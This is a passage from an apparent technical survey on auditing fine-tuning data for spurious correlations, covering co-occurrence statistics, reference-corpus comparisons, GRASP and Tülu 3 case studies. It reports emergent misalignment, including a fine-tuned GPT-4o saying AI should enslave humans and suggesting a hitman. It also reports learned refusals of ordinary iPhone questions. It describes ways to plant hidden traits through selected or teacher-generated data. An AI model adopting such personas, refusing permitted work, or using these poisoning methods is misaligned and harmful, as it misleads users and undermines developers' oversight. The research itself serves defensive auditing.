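Planted correlations show whether a search can find a known link, but not how many of its other results are real. To check the other results, Jiang and colleagues searched 5,000 internet comments from CivilComments and 5,000 texts from the Pile. They kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.6 and a similarity below 0.2.

They then had a language model write a new label for each latent and judge whether the property in the label was present in each of 1,000 of the texts. They used these judgements to calculate a second, "verified" NPMI. The pairs from the SAE search generally had higher verified scores than those suggested by a language model or by a correlated topic model, an older statistical method that groups words into related topics. Most of 100 randomly chosen pairs of latents had low scores.

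This is good evidence that a high NPMI between latents usually reflects a real link between the properties they describe. It is weaker evidence that the SAE search is better than the alternatives, because the researchers selected the SAE pairs for their high NPMI and then judged every method by NPMI. By contrast, they asked the language model for correlations "even if small". Many of the language model's suggestions were true but obvious, such as the link between writing about music and mentioning particular songs, which had a verified NPMI of 0.86. Others were wrong. For example, the model suggested that criticism of the media went with discussion of Russian interference in elections, but the two never occurred together in the sample.

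The check is also less reliable for rare pairs because it covers only a fifth of the texts. If two concepts occur together in five of the 5,000 texts, the sample has about a one in three chance of missing all five.

In the comments, latents for offensive language occurred with latents for race, gender and religion, and the language model's judgements confirmed most of these links. In the Pile, the search found patterns characteristic of StackExchange and Wikipedia, which an auditor could explain by stratifying by source. In Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, the same method found an odd link between prompts and responses that the language model had missed.

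Verification confirms that two properties occur together, but not that the link is spurious. A legitimate link, such as the one between steps and numbered lists, would pass the same check if its NPMI were high enough.

### What the similarity filter hides

The label-similarity filter is meant to remove ordinary links like this one. It works well for pairs such as dogs and pets, where one concept nearly implies the other. But two concepts can have similar meanings and still form an artifact.

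Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that contradicts correct arithmetic. In training data, this behaviour might appear as a link between prompts labelled "asks whether an equation is correct" and responses labelled "calls an equation incorrect". The filter would probably discard this pair because its labels are so similar, even though the unwanted behaviour lies in the small difference between them. The filter could also hide a tendency to agree with criticism or to answer angry messages angrily.

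It also keeps many normal links. The labels "asks for a recipe" and "quantities in grams" are not very similar, but it is unsurprising to find them together. Similarity in meaning only roughly indicates whether two things usually occur together, while a reference corpus can measure this directly.

Jiang and colleagues also had a language model remove latents whose labels described only generic formatting, grammar or common sentence structure. This makes the list much shorter, but in fine-tuning data it could hide unwanted habits, which often concern format, such as starting every reply with a heading. An auditor could keep these latents in a separate list, and sort pairs by similarity instead of deleting those above a threshold.

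### Errors that come from the latents

Wrong labels are a particular problem for this search because it looks for latents that often occur together although their labels seem unrelated, and a wrong label can make related latents seem unrelated. Suppose a latent labelled "proverbs" actually responds to animal names. It will be active in many replies about pets, and the labels "pets" and "proverbs" are different enough to pass the filter. The auditor then sees a surprising link between pets and proverbs, when the answer has only stayed on the topic of the question.

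Jiang and colleagues removed pairs of latents that were mostly active on the same or neighbouring tokens. That check can't detect a wrong label when one latent is active in the prompt and the other in the response. Writing new labels from the rows in question helps more.

The researchers' separate test of label quality sampled only latents active in more than 10% of the texts. It therefore gives little evidence about how well rare latents are labeled, and rare latents are the most likely to reach the top of a list sorted by NPMI.

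A concept may also be spread over several latents. In this study's SAE, 537 latents have the label "Offensive request from the user". Feature absorption can also divide a concept among latents.

Suppose that 250 of the 400 pet prompts are about dogs, and that the pet latent stays at zero on all of them because a dog latent covers them. If proverbs are equally common in both groups, the counts become:

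| Latent in the prompt | Prompts | Replies that end with a proverb | PMI | NPMI | NPMI above 0.6? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Pets, without absorption | 400 | 120 | 4.32 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Dogs | 250 | 75 | 4.32 | 0.61 | Yes |
| Pets, after absorption | 150 | 45 | 4.32 | 0.55 | No |

PMI stays the same because proverbs are still 20 times as common as expected in each group. NPMI falls because the joint counts are smaller. The auditor would see a link between dogs and proverbs but might not realise that it extends to other pets. If the prompts were divided equally among three latents, each with 40 proverbs, all three would have an NPMI of 0.54 and the search would miss the link completely. G² falls even more, from 663 to 212 for the pet latent after absorption.

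Missed cases have the same effect. If the proverb latent were active on only half of the proverbs, chosen at random, its NPMI with pets would be 0.59, just below the threshold. An auditor can reduce these errors by merging latents with nearly identical labels before counting, but this works only if the labels are right.

Merging can't help if the SAE has no latent for the concept. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with ten planted texts per thousand, using SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model than the Llama 3.3 70B they had used before. An SAE with about 65,000 latents recovered some of the planted correlations, but with much more noise. One with about 16,000 latents recovered none, probably because it often lacked the concepts it needed. For example, none of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic".

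## When the unwanted feature is in every example

PMI, NPMI and G² are all 0 for the association between the cheerful persona and pet prompts. They are also 0 for any other feature that appears in every response.

### Why a constant feature scores zero

Suppose that a dataset has *n* rows, that a prompt concept occurs in *a* of them, and that a response concept occurs in all of them. Every row with the prompt concept also has the response concept, so the joint count is *a*. The expected count is *a* × *n* / *n*, which is also *a*. The scores follow from this:

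- PMI is log₂ (*a* / *a*) = log₂ 1 = 0.
- G² is 0. Two cells contain rows, and their counts, *a* and *n* − *a*, equal the expected counts, so each contributes its count times ln 1. The other two cells are empty and contribute nothing.
- Fisher's p-value is 1, because only one table is possible.
- NPMI is 0 as well, unless the prompt concept is also in every row, which makes it 0 / 0.

For pet prompts, the four cells are 400, 0, 9,600 and 0 whether the constant feature is cheerfulness or the English language. A better formula wouldn't help, because any measure that uses only the table must score both features the same. Yet training on cheerful answers may change how the model answers everyone, while a model that already answers in English has nothing to learn from the answers being in English.

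Nearly constant features have almost the same problem. If a response concept occurs in a share *q* of all rows, no prompt concept can raise its rate above 100%, so PMI can't exceed log₂ (1 / *q*). The limit is 0.01 for a feature in 99% of rows and 0.51 for one in 70%. Church and Hanks's threshold of 3 therefore rules out every response concept that occurs in more than an eighth of the data. A search may still find the exceptions, such as a topic on which the replies are not cheerful, but it won't find the cheerfulness itself.

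### The insecure-code experiment

Emergent misalignment shows that a feature can matter a lot even when it is in every example. In an experiment first published in 2025, and described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. The requests didn't mention security, but every reply consisted only of code with a security flaw, without comment or explanation.

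The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When asked for its thoughts about AI, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time after the same kind of training.

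Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example to use in teaching. Neither produced similar misalignment. The researchers therefore suspect that the cause is the intent the replies seem to reveal, not the code alone. The same insecure code appears malicious when an assistant slips it into a program and helpful when a user has asked for it for a class.

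A table of counts can't distinguish the harmful dataset from the educational one. In the harmful dataset, insecure code is in all 6,000 replies, so its PMI and G² with every prompt concept are 0. In the educational dataset, every prompt also requests insecure code, so the NPMI between the request and the insecure code is 0 / 0, which is undefined. These measures can't detect a link in either dataset, but only training on the harmful one makes the model misaligned.

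A feature can be hard to detect with PMI even if it isn't in every example. Betley and colleagues cite later work that mixed insecure code with harmless examples and found that emergent misalignment occurred only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure. PMI can't exceed 0.42 for a feature that common, so it would have been low in every mix that produced the effect.

### How a persona becomes tied to a task

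Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain these results with the causal graph from the first section, in which the way a dataset is curated determines both its task and its persona. They treat a model's answer as a mixture of the answers that different personas would give:

P(reply | prompt) = sum over personas of P(reply | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt)

Before fine-tuning, the prompt largely determines which persona the model adopts. The model answers a question about software security as an engineer would, and a child's question as a teacher would. The insecure code in every row makes a malicious persona more probable, and no row contains a prompt that the model answers without this persona. The persona therefore becomes more probable for all prompts, including those about husbands and boredom.

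On this account, an association between persona and task is spurious if the original model gave it a low probability. Suppose a model would give only 1% of its replies in a cheerful voice. Each cheerful row then has a surprisal of log₂(1 / 0.01) = 6.6 bits. If the model would write 99% of its replies in English, the surprisal of each English row is only 0.01 bits. Training changes a model more when the data is less probable under that model, so a cheerful voice in every row should have a much larger effect than English in every row. The educational control fits this explanation, because it is normal for an assistant to provide a requested example.

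The papers disagree about where the insecure code came from. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say GPT-4o wrote it under instructions to hide flaws as a malicious actor would. Betley and colleagues say they adapted the tasks from an earlier dataset. The causal account can hold either way, since the code looks deceptive to a reader in both cases. But the experiment then tests what the training examples imply about the assistant, not what their curator intended.

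### Reading the persona from a trial fine-tune

Since the persona doesn't show up in the counts, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for it in the weights of a model that has already trained on the data. Their method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute because it keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction, Δ*W*, to each of many weight matrices. Each row of the data changes Δ*W* in some direction, and the final correction is roughly the sum of these changes.

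The method splits the push from each row into a persona part and a task part, and makes three assumptions about them:

- The persona part has the same direction in every row and differs only in size.
- The task part is spread over many directions, because a complex task has many subtopics. Insecure code, for instance, includes database attacks, memory errors and passwords left in the program.
- The persona surprises the model, so its average push is much stronger than that of the task.

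If all three hold, the persona pushes add up in one direction while the task pushes are spread over many. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, breaks Δ*W* into separate patterns ordered by size, and the largest should be the persona. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove a lower limit on how closely the two match:

match ≥ 1 − (2 / √*r*) × (task strength / persona strength) − noise

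Here *r* is the number of directions the task is spread over, and a match of 1 is perfect. The noise shrinks as the dataset grows. If the persona is five times as strong as the task and the task covers 25 directions, the match is at least 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92, apart from noise. If the persona and task are equally strong and the task covers four directions, the lower bound is 0, which guarantees nothing.

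The third assumption matters most, because if the persona is by far the strongest consistent push, we would expect the largest pattern to resemble it. An auditor cannot check this assumption without already knowing what the persona is. In two of the paper's experiments, the largest pattern accounted for 60% and 63% of the variation in Δ*W*. One direction therefore dominated, but an auditor could not tell from these percentages what it represented.

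The researchers then discard the trial model and train again from the start. At every step, they remove the part of the update that lies along the largest pattern from the trial. This method, which they call GRASP, prevents fine-tuning from strengthening the persona but leaves in place whatever the original model had learned about it.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behaviour: ordinary training | Unwanted behaviour: GRASP | Task score: ordinary training | Task score: GRASP |
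|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 |
| Financial advice from Reddit | 0.473 right-leaning | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 |

The misalignment figures leave out incoherent answers. With those included, ordinary training on insecure code gave 59.1% misalignment, while GRASP still gave 0% of 800 answers, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. A version that found the direction from labelled examples of misaligned answers did worse, with 1.0% misalignment after one pass through the data and 9.8% after two, again including incoherent answers.

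These results support the account better than the theorem does. If the largest pattern had been the task, removing it should have stopped the model from learning to write insecure code.

The Reddit result is weaker. The original model's right-leaning score was 0.336, so GRASP prevented a little over half of the shift. The original model also scored 1.69 for the substance of its financial advice, so both fine-tuned versions gave poorer advice than it did. The unwanted feature also isn't strictly constant in this dataset, since 2,385 of the 3,407 documents lean right and the rest are neutral.

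GRASP requires a full trial run before the real one, and it doesn't identify the factor it removes. It also doesn't distinguish a harmful persona from one the dataset's creators intended. If a company deliberately made all its replies cheerful, GRASP might well remove the cheerfulness.

### Comparing the data with a reference corpus

An auditor can find a constant feature without training a model by comparing the dataset with other text. Linguists call this keyword analysis. They count each word in the collection they are studying and in a reference corpus. Keywords are the words that are unusually frequent in the collection compared with the reference corpus, and a word's keyness is how much it stands out. Gries used this method to compare the words in Clinton's and Trump's speeches.

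The calculation uses the same 2×2 table as before, but one of the two concepts is now the collection that a row belongs to. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reference replies are cheerful:

| | Cheerful | Not cheerful | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning data | 10,000 (5,050) | 0 (4,950) | 10,000 |
| Reference corpus | 100 (5,050) | 9,900 (4,950) | 10,000 |

The numbers in brackets are the expected counts. Cheerfulness now varies between rows, so the measures work again. G² is about 26,600. The highest score within the dataset was 965, for steps and numbered lists. With 0.5 added to each cell, the log odds ratio is 14.5.

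PMI is only 0.99, because half of all the rows come from the fine-tuning data, which limits PMI to 1. The ratio of the two rates, 100% to 1%, is a simpler measure of strength. Its base-2 logarithm is 6.6, which is also the surprise, in bits, of a cheerful reply from a model that gives 1% of its replies in that voice. A reference corpus therefore stands in for the original model's probabilities, and how well it does so depends on which text the auditor chooses.

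The next table shows how often four response concepts occur in the fine-tuning data and in three possible references, each with 10,000 replies:

| Response concept | Fine-tuning data | Chat logs in many languages | An older cheerful assistant | Original model, same prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheerful persona | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Written in English | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
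| Numbered list | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,900 |
| Ends with a proverb | 150 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Cheerfulness is 99 percentage points more common than in the chat logs, English 50 points and numbered lists 20 points. The last two differences are real but not useful. Compared with the older assistant's data, only the proverbs stand out, and the persona is missed again because it is also present in the reference. A firm could easily make this mistake, since its own earlier data is often the most convenient reference.

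The original model's replies to the same prompts are probably the best comparison text for an audit. Using the same prompts cancels out differences in topic, leaving the differences that training could teach the model. The auditor has to generate these replies, but that usually costs less than fine-tuning a trial model and testing it.

The choice between strength and frequency affects the ranking here too. In the comparison with the chat logs, proverbs rank last by the difference in percentage points (1.3) but second by the ratio of the rates (7.5).

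### Dataset diffing with SAE latents

Jiang and colleagues make this comparison with SAE latents and call it dataset diffing. For each latent, they calculate the share of documents in which it is active, subtract the share in the reference dataset, and list the latents with the largest differences. If there are several reference datasets, they subtract the highest reference share, so a feature stands out only if it is rarer in every reference.

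One of their tests closely resembles the case of a constant feature. They had a model answer the same questions in a different tone for each dataset, so every answer in a dataset shared the same tone. GPT-5 then compared the top five latents with the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related property and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.8, and in a similar test with film genres it was 0.75. Some matches were indirect. For an "organized" tone, one of the top latents was about transitions between questions and answers in educational material.

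The method also found differences between a fine-tuned model and the model it came from. LLaVA-Next is a version of the language model Vicuna-7B trained to handle images. On 1,000 ordinary chat prompts, LLaVA-Next inserted stray words such as "nobody" 8.6 percentage points more often than Vicuna-7B and was sarcastic 5 points more often. Comparisons that relied on a language model alone used two to eight times as many tokens and generally found smaller differences.

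It is less clear whether diffing would have warned an auditor of emergent misalignment. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) compares insecure with secure code and identifies the SAE latents that best separate them. The descriptions of these latents mention user permissions, file paths, and input and output handling. An auditor who read them would learn that the code does something unusual with files, but would have little reason to expect the fine-tuned model to give advice about hitmen.

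Minegishi and colleagues instead attribute the spread of harm to overlap between features. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Training that strengthens one feature also strengthens others in proportion to their cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In five open models, features for insecure code had an average similarity of between 0.14 and 0.30 to features for toxic language, compared with less than 0.08 for secure code.

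Counts don't capture this similarity, which can be used to screen data. The researchers mixed rows that cause misalignment with rows that don't, then removed the half closest to the toxic features. Misaligned answers fell by 34.5%, far more than after random removal, but most remained. Similarity predicts misalignment poorly across model families. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest similarity of the five models but gave 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss 20B had a lower similarity and gave 81.

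### Telling an artifact from a genre

A reference corpus can also show whether a link between two concepts is normal. The auditor calculates the log odds ratio for the pair in both collections and subtracts one from the other. Suppose that the reference contains 10,000 rows with these counts:

| Pair | Prompt concept | Response concept | Joint count | Log odds ratio in the reference | Log odds ratio in the fine-tuning data | Difference |
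|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steps and numbered lists | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 1.37 | 1.39 | 0.02 |
| Pets and proverbs | 200 | 100 | 2 | 0.00 | 4.92 | 4.92 |

Requests for steps are four times as common in the fine-tuning data as in the reference data, but they are associated with lists equally strongly in both, so the pair almost drops out of the ranking. Pets and proverbs are not associated in the reference data, so that pair keeps its full score.

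The reference has to be large, however. In this one, only two rows contain both pets and proverbs, so the standard error of the log odds ratio is 0.72, compared with 0.21 in the fine-tuning data. For pairs of rarer concepts, a reference of this size would usually have no rows containing both.

### Signals that no concept count can read

Some datasets change a model through properties that nobody would put on a list of concepts. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 25,800 of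 these sequences without mentioning cats.

The result depended almost entirely on how the student was trained. With 25,800 sequences, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training adjusted all its weights, and 87% of the time when training used the most restricted form of LoRA. With 500,000 sequences, adjusting all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. The two students trained on 25,800 sequences had the same rows, and therefore the same counts, so no statistic calculated from the dataset alone could have predicted both outcomes.

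Counting can still reveal something about such data. One of several proposed explanations that Feng and colleagues mention is that making "owl" more probable inside a model also makes certain unrelated tokens more probable. If so, an auditor could compare the data with number sequences from an unprompted teacher and find that some numbers are too frequent. But the connection between those numbers and owls exists only in the model's weights.

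Occasionally the numbers can be interpreted. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil, had it generate 14,927 number sequences, and then removed the instruction from the data. Numbers such as 666 and 911 were frequent, and models trained on the sequences gave misaligned answers, especially when a question had the same format as the training data. A keyword analysis would probably have listed 666, but no number has a similar association with a love of cats.

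### Logit-linear selection

A hidden signal doesn't require specially written data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced logit-linear selection, which plants a trait by choosing rows from an existing dataset. It starts with a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You really love owls", and scores each row by how much the instruction changes the probability that a model gives to the response:

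score = log P(response | prompt, instruction) − log P(response | prompt)

A positive score means that instructing a model to love owls would make it slightly more likely to write this response, even if the response is about tax. The method keeps the highest-scoring rows and trains a student model on them without the instruction.

The explanation relies on an approximation by Aden-Ali and colleagues, who represent each instruction as one vector and each prompt with its response as another. The log-probability of the response is then close to the inner product of the two vectors, and the score measures how far a row's vector points in the instruction's direction. In lecture notes on the same work, Syla and Li (2026) show that training on many rows moves the model roughly along the sum of their vectors. In that sum, unrelated parts tend to cancel, while a small part shared across rows accumulates.

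Suppose the instruction raises the log-probability of each response by 0.005 on average, which increases the probability by about 0.5%, and that this effect varies between rows with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a single row, the average effect is a twentieth of the standard deviation, so reading the row won't reveal it. Over 25,000 rows, the average effects add up to 125, while the random variation in the total has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √25,000 = 15.8. The total is almost eight standard deviations above zero.

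Aden-Ali and colleagues made a student model answer in Spanish by training it on selected rows from a dataset with no Spanish in it. According to Syla and Li, Aden-Ali's team also removed examples directly related to the target behaviour. The selected rows can also affect models from other families, whereas most number sequences work best when teacher and student are the same model.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) confirmed this with a small teacher model. They selected 25,000 of 740,000 rows for either flattery or malice, and these rows increased the chosen trait in the teacher and in four unrelated models.

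These experiments used preference data, in which each row has a better and a worse response and the score is the difference between the two. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect the method to work less well on ordinary fine-tuning data, whose rows are less varied and share strong directions of their own. Ye and colleagues used the method on such data as one of four ways to build their collection of misleading datasets. They found that methods of this kind work better for simple preferences than for open-ended behaviour.

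### Recovering the hidden instruction

Hu and colleagues also showed that the trait can be recovered from the data, although not by counting. Their method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that makes the dataset's responses most probable under the original model. In theory, if a teacher wrote the responses under some instruction, no other instruction makes them more probable on average.

Searching through all possible texts is impractical, so SALVE first optimises 128 vectors that replace the instruction. It then prompts the model to put these vectors into words and builds up the answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict a sample of 256 rows. On number sequences from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. Seven other prompt-search methods never named it. SALVE also found the animal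 in data that had barely changed the student's preferences, so a positive result shows that the data contains a signal, but doesn't show that a model will learn it.

On the preference data, at least one of three attempts usually produced a prompt that revealed the flattery or malice, while randomly chosen rows almost always gave generic prompts. Some recovered prompts also contained invented details, including a remark about carbohydrates. Hu and colleagues tested the method mainly on datasets they had built to carry a trait, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary data with many mixed influences is still uncertain.

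A single instruction is well suited to describing what all the rows have in common. For the invented dataset, SALVE might well return an instruction to be cheerful, which the tables of counts can't show. The instruction would be less likely to mention proverbs, which end only 150 of the 10,000 replies and are easy to find with the tables.

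## Which dataset correlations models learn

An association measure finds correlations in a dataset, but a model trained on that dataset may not learn them. Checking whether it did requires both the data and the model. Both are public for Tülu 3, so much of the evidence comes from it.

### "I hope it is correct"

Jiang and colleagues calculated NPMI between prompt latents and response latents in 10,000 rows of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. Prompt latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) were associated with response latents for "hope". The researchers read the rows behind these pairs and found maths solutions containing the sentence "I hope it is correct". That sentence came from a formatting instruction to the language model that wrote the solutions. It is unclear whether Tülu 3's makers wanted their own model to learn it.

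Further comparisons within the data gave the researchers five features of a prompt that might trigger the sentence, and they tested Tülu 3 on new prompts that varied all five. The model had learned to add the sentence when a problem had several parts and involved a character. These two features also triggered it on some coding prompts, although the link in the data was with maths. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used the sentence.

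NPMI therefore found a habit that the model had learned, but it identified the trigger less exactly. Maths was not necessary to produce the habit, and the character was not among the pairs that first drew attention.

Murray and colleagues found the same sentence by working backward from Tülu 3's answers. They report that it appears in more than 100,000 rows, and that 93% of prompts with parts numbered "1." and "2." receive it. If exactly 100,000 of the 939,344 rows contain the sentence, and all 100,000 answer two-part prompts, the pair has an NPMI of 0.97 and a G² of about 580,000. Only plain PMI, at 3.1, would rank the pair below rare coincidences. A link this frequent and reliable is easy to detect, so this case doesn't show that NPMI is better than G² or an exact lower bound.

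Murray and colleagues also tested whether the data caused the behavior. They trained models on different numbers of these rows, some unchanged and some with the sentence deleted. A model fine-tuned without the sentence never produced it, which rules out pretraining as the source. In the other models, the sentence's frequency rose with the number of original rows and fell with the number of edited ones. The researchers conclude that Tülu 3 learns a probability of adding the sentence. The closest quantity in the 2×2 table is the percentage of prompts with the trigger that receive the response, one of the two percentages that ΔP compares.

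### Chunky post-training

Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many blocks, each meant to teach one behaviour. The prompts in a block often share other features, and a model can learn those features as cues for the behaviour. Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training.

They built SURF to search for such failures automatically, using only a model's answers. A user describes a failure, such as contradicting someone who is right. In each round, a language model writes roughly 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes like "uses formal vocabulary". The model under test answers them, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure. Attributes from prompts with high-scoring answers are more likely to be chosen in the next round.

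SURF found failures in every model the researchers tested. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 52% of the 75 final prompts led to an unjustified contradiction, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures come from a search for bad cases, so they don't estimate how often users would encounter such failures. When the researchers rephrased the prompts and sampled 100 answers to each version, the average failure rate in most experiments was still in the tens of percent, which suggests the failures didn't depend on the exact wording.

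Some triggers don't match any concept an auditor would think to count. Haiku 4.5 wrongly rejected the sum in all 20 answers to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and in none of the 20 answers to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Murray and colleagues tried dozens of wordings and found no clear pattern.

For Tülu 3, they could look for causes in the data:

| Feature of the prompt | Pattern in the fine-tuning data | Behaviour of Tülu 3 |
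|---|---|---|
| Formal vocabulary | "Elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset | Writes code that nobody requested |
| Question about who made an AI model | 220 prompts teach the model that Ai2 made it | Sometimes credits Ai2 with other companies' models |
| LaTeX in a maths problem | LaTeX is in 23% of prompts in one maths dataset and 0.07% in the others | Writes code for a maths tool and invents the output |
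| Headings such as "Context:" | Data-extraction tasks ask for answers like "YES" | Skips its working on logic problems |
| "iPhone 13" | Several responses refuse to give technical details | Refuses ordinary questions about the phone |

The 220 identity prompts make up about 0.02% of the data. If they are the only prompts that receive a response naming Ai2 as the creator, the pair has an NPMI of 1 and a G² of about 4,100. The G² for "I hope it is correct" is about 140 times as high, yet Tülu 3 learned both links and applied them too widely. A low G² in a large dataset is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a reliable link. The iPhone refusals also support this, with even fewer rows.

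In the LaTeX example, the maths dataset numinamath supplies 6.8% of the rows, and 65% of its responses use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run sympy, so it sometimes makes up the result. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to problems from another maths dataset without changing their meaning, the model's use of sympy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell.

Most numinamath prompts contain no LaTeX, but a maths prompt with LaTeX almost certainly comes from numinamath. Even if all the other rows in the mixture were maths, numinamath would supply 96% of the maths prompts with LaTeX. LaTeX in a maths prompt therefore identifies the source, and the source predicts sympy. Stratifying by source could remove the link between LaTeX and sympy from the table, although the model plainly learned it.

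The headings had a similar effect. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of the data-extraction tasks, without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average, often answering with a single word, and its performance dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, gave answers of nearly the same length and accuracy as before, so it is unlikely that the new style simply made the questions harder.

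### Hit counts without a base rate

Murray and colleagues traced several of these behaviours with a second tool, TURF. It starts from one bad answer and works backwards:

1. A language model lists ten attributes of the answer without knowing which rule it broke. A second model, which does know, picks the three most responsible.
2. For each of these, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
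3. It counts how often each of the 25,000 clusters of prompt attributes occurs among the matching rows. This is the cluster's hit count.
4. It names as the trigger whichever attribute of the original prompt has the highest hit count.

Formal and elaborate vocabulary triggered unrequested code, with 831 hits out of 1,000. A question about an AI model's creator triggered the false claims about Ai2, with 212 hits.

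A hit count is a joint count without an expected count to compare it with. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 prompts in the invented dataset are polite. Of the 150 replies that end with a proverb, about 135 would then answer polite prompts, and 120 answer prompts about pets. If a prompt has both features, someone ranking them by hit count would pick politeness as the trigger. But the counts expected by chance are 135 for polite prompts and 6 for prompts about pets, so politeness makes no difference, while replies to prompts about pets end with a proverb 20 times as often as expected.

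The same correction reverses the order of Tülu 3's two triggers under plausible assumptions. With 220 identity prompts among 940,000 rows, 1,000 random rows would contain 0.23 of them on average, so 212 hits is about 900 times the expected number. Formal vocabulary had 831 hits, so its ratio could be higher only if fewer than one prompt in 1,000 were formal. The ratio would be about 4 if a fifth of all prompts were formal, and about 1 if four-fifths were.

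Separate evidence supports the link with formal vocabulary. One coding dataset contains 85% of the uses of "elucidate", and no dataset supplies more than 16% of Tülu 3's rows, so the word is at least five times as common there as it would be if spread evenly. TURF also considers only the ten attributes that a language model listed for the failing prompt, which excludes some trivial features. But a rare attribute that is the true trigger can still rank below common ones. The clusters already cover the whole dataset, so an auditor could easily count how often each one occurs and divide its hits by the number expected from that frequency.

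TURF requires a known failure, while an NPMI search can suggest failures that nobody has seen. Murray and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary and suggest combining them.

### Adding and removing rows

The strongest evidence that such links cause behaviour comes from retraining. The coconot part of Tülu 3's data has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of them ask about inventions that never happened, such as James Watt's invention of the airplane, and the responses deny the premise. Tülu 3 also learned to deny true premises. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked for the date of the invention.

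Murray and colleagues trained models on varying numbers of these denials and of correct answers to questions about real inventions. Removing denials and adding correct answers each reduced the false rejections. In every case the models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises, so they kept the intended skill.

A 2×2 table captures much of this. Before the new rows were added, every question about when someone invented something came with a denial, and the new rows weaken that link. But when the researchers also removed the rest of coconot, which contains no questions in this format, the model rejected true facts less often. The counts for invention questions alone would not have predicted that. Training on thousands of other disagreements had apparently made the model more likely to disagree about inventions too.

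Later training doesn't reliably remove these habits. Tülu 3 has public versions from before and after two further stages, preference training and reinforcement learning. Across these stages, some habits grew stronger and others weaker in ways that Murray and colleagues couldn't predict, but the habits generally didn't disappear. They also persisted in the versions with 70 and 405 billion parameters, although the 8-billion-parameter version usually showed them most.

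Earlier conversation has a more consistent effect. Placing other exchanges before the question about an invention made Tülu 3 less likely to reject a true fact, even when those exchanges were examples of denials. The training rows had no preceding conversation, so adding one may make the prompt less like the training data. An auditor testing for a learned link should use both short prompts like those in the data and realistic ones, because using only one kind could give misleading results.

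### When two features always occur together

Suppose that the 400 prompts about pets, and no others, are typed entirely in lower case. "Mentions a pet" and "lower case" then occur in the same rows. Each occurs with a proverb in 120 rows, compared with an expected count of 6, so PMI, G², Fisher's exact test and the log odds ratio all score the two features identically. The trained model might add proverbs when a prompt mentions a pet, when it is in lower case, or only when both are true. These behaviors differ only on prompts with one feature but not the other, and the dataset contains no such prompts.

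Experiments with the small open model Qwen3-1.7B show that models consistently favor some features over others when the features fit the training data equally well. In a typical experiment, researchers fine-tuned the model to sort passages into two categories, X and Y. All the X passages were computer code with Spanish text, and all the Y passages were English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted the passages by language, although a rule about code also fitted the training data.

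The researchers repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a number called its feature strength. The difference between two strengths estimates how strongly the model will favor one feature over the other, much as the difference between two chess ratings estimates the result of a game. When they left out a pair and calculated the strengths from the rest, the strengths correctly predicted which feature in that pair the model would favor 92.4% of the time.

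Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest, while lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. For example, if every dishonest answer in a dataset is also informal, a model trained to tell dishonest answers from honest ones will probably learn to detect informality. The safety-related features, especially harmfulness, were stronger in a larger model with 27 billion parameters.

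These results mainly concern sorting texts, while most fine-tuning teaches a model how to respond. The researchers therefore also trained the model to behave differently on the two kinds of passage, for instance cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other. When the two features clearly differed in strength, the model's behaviour followed the same feature as in the sorting task.

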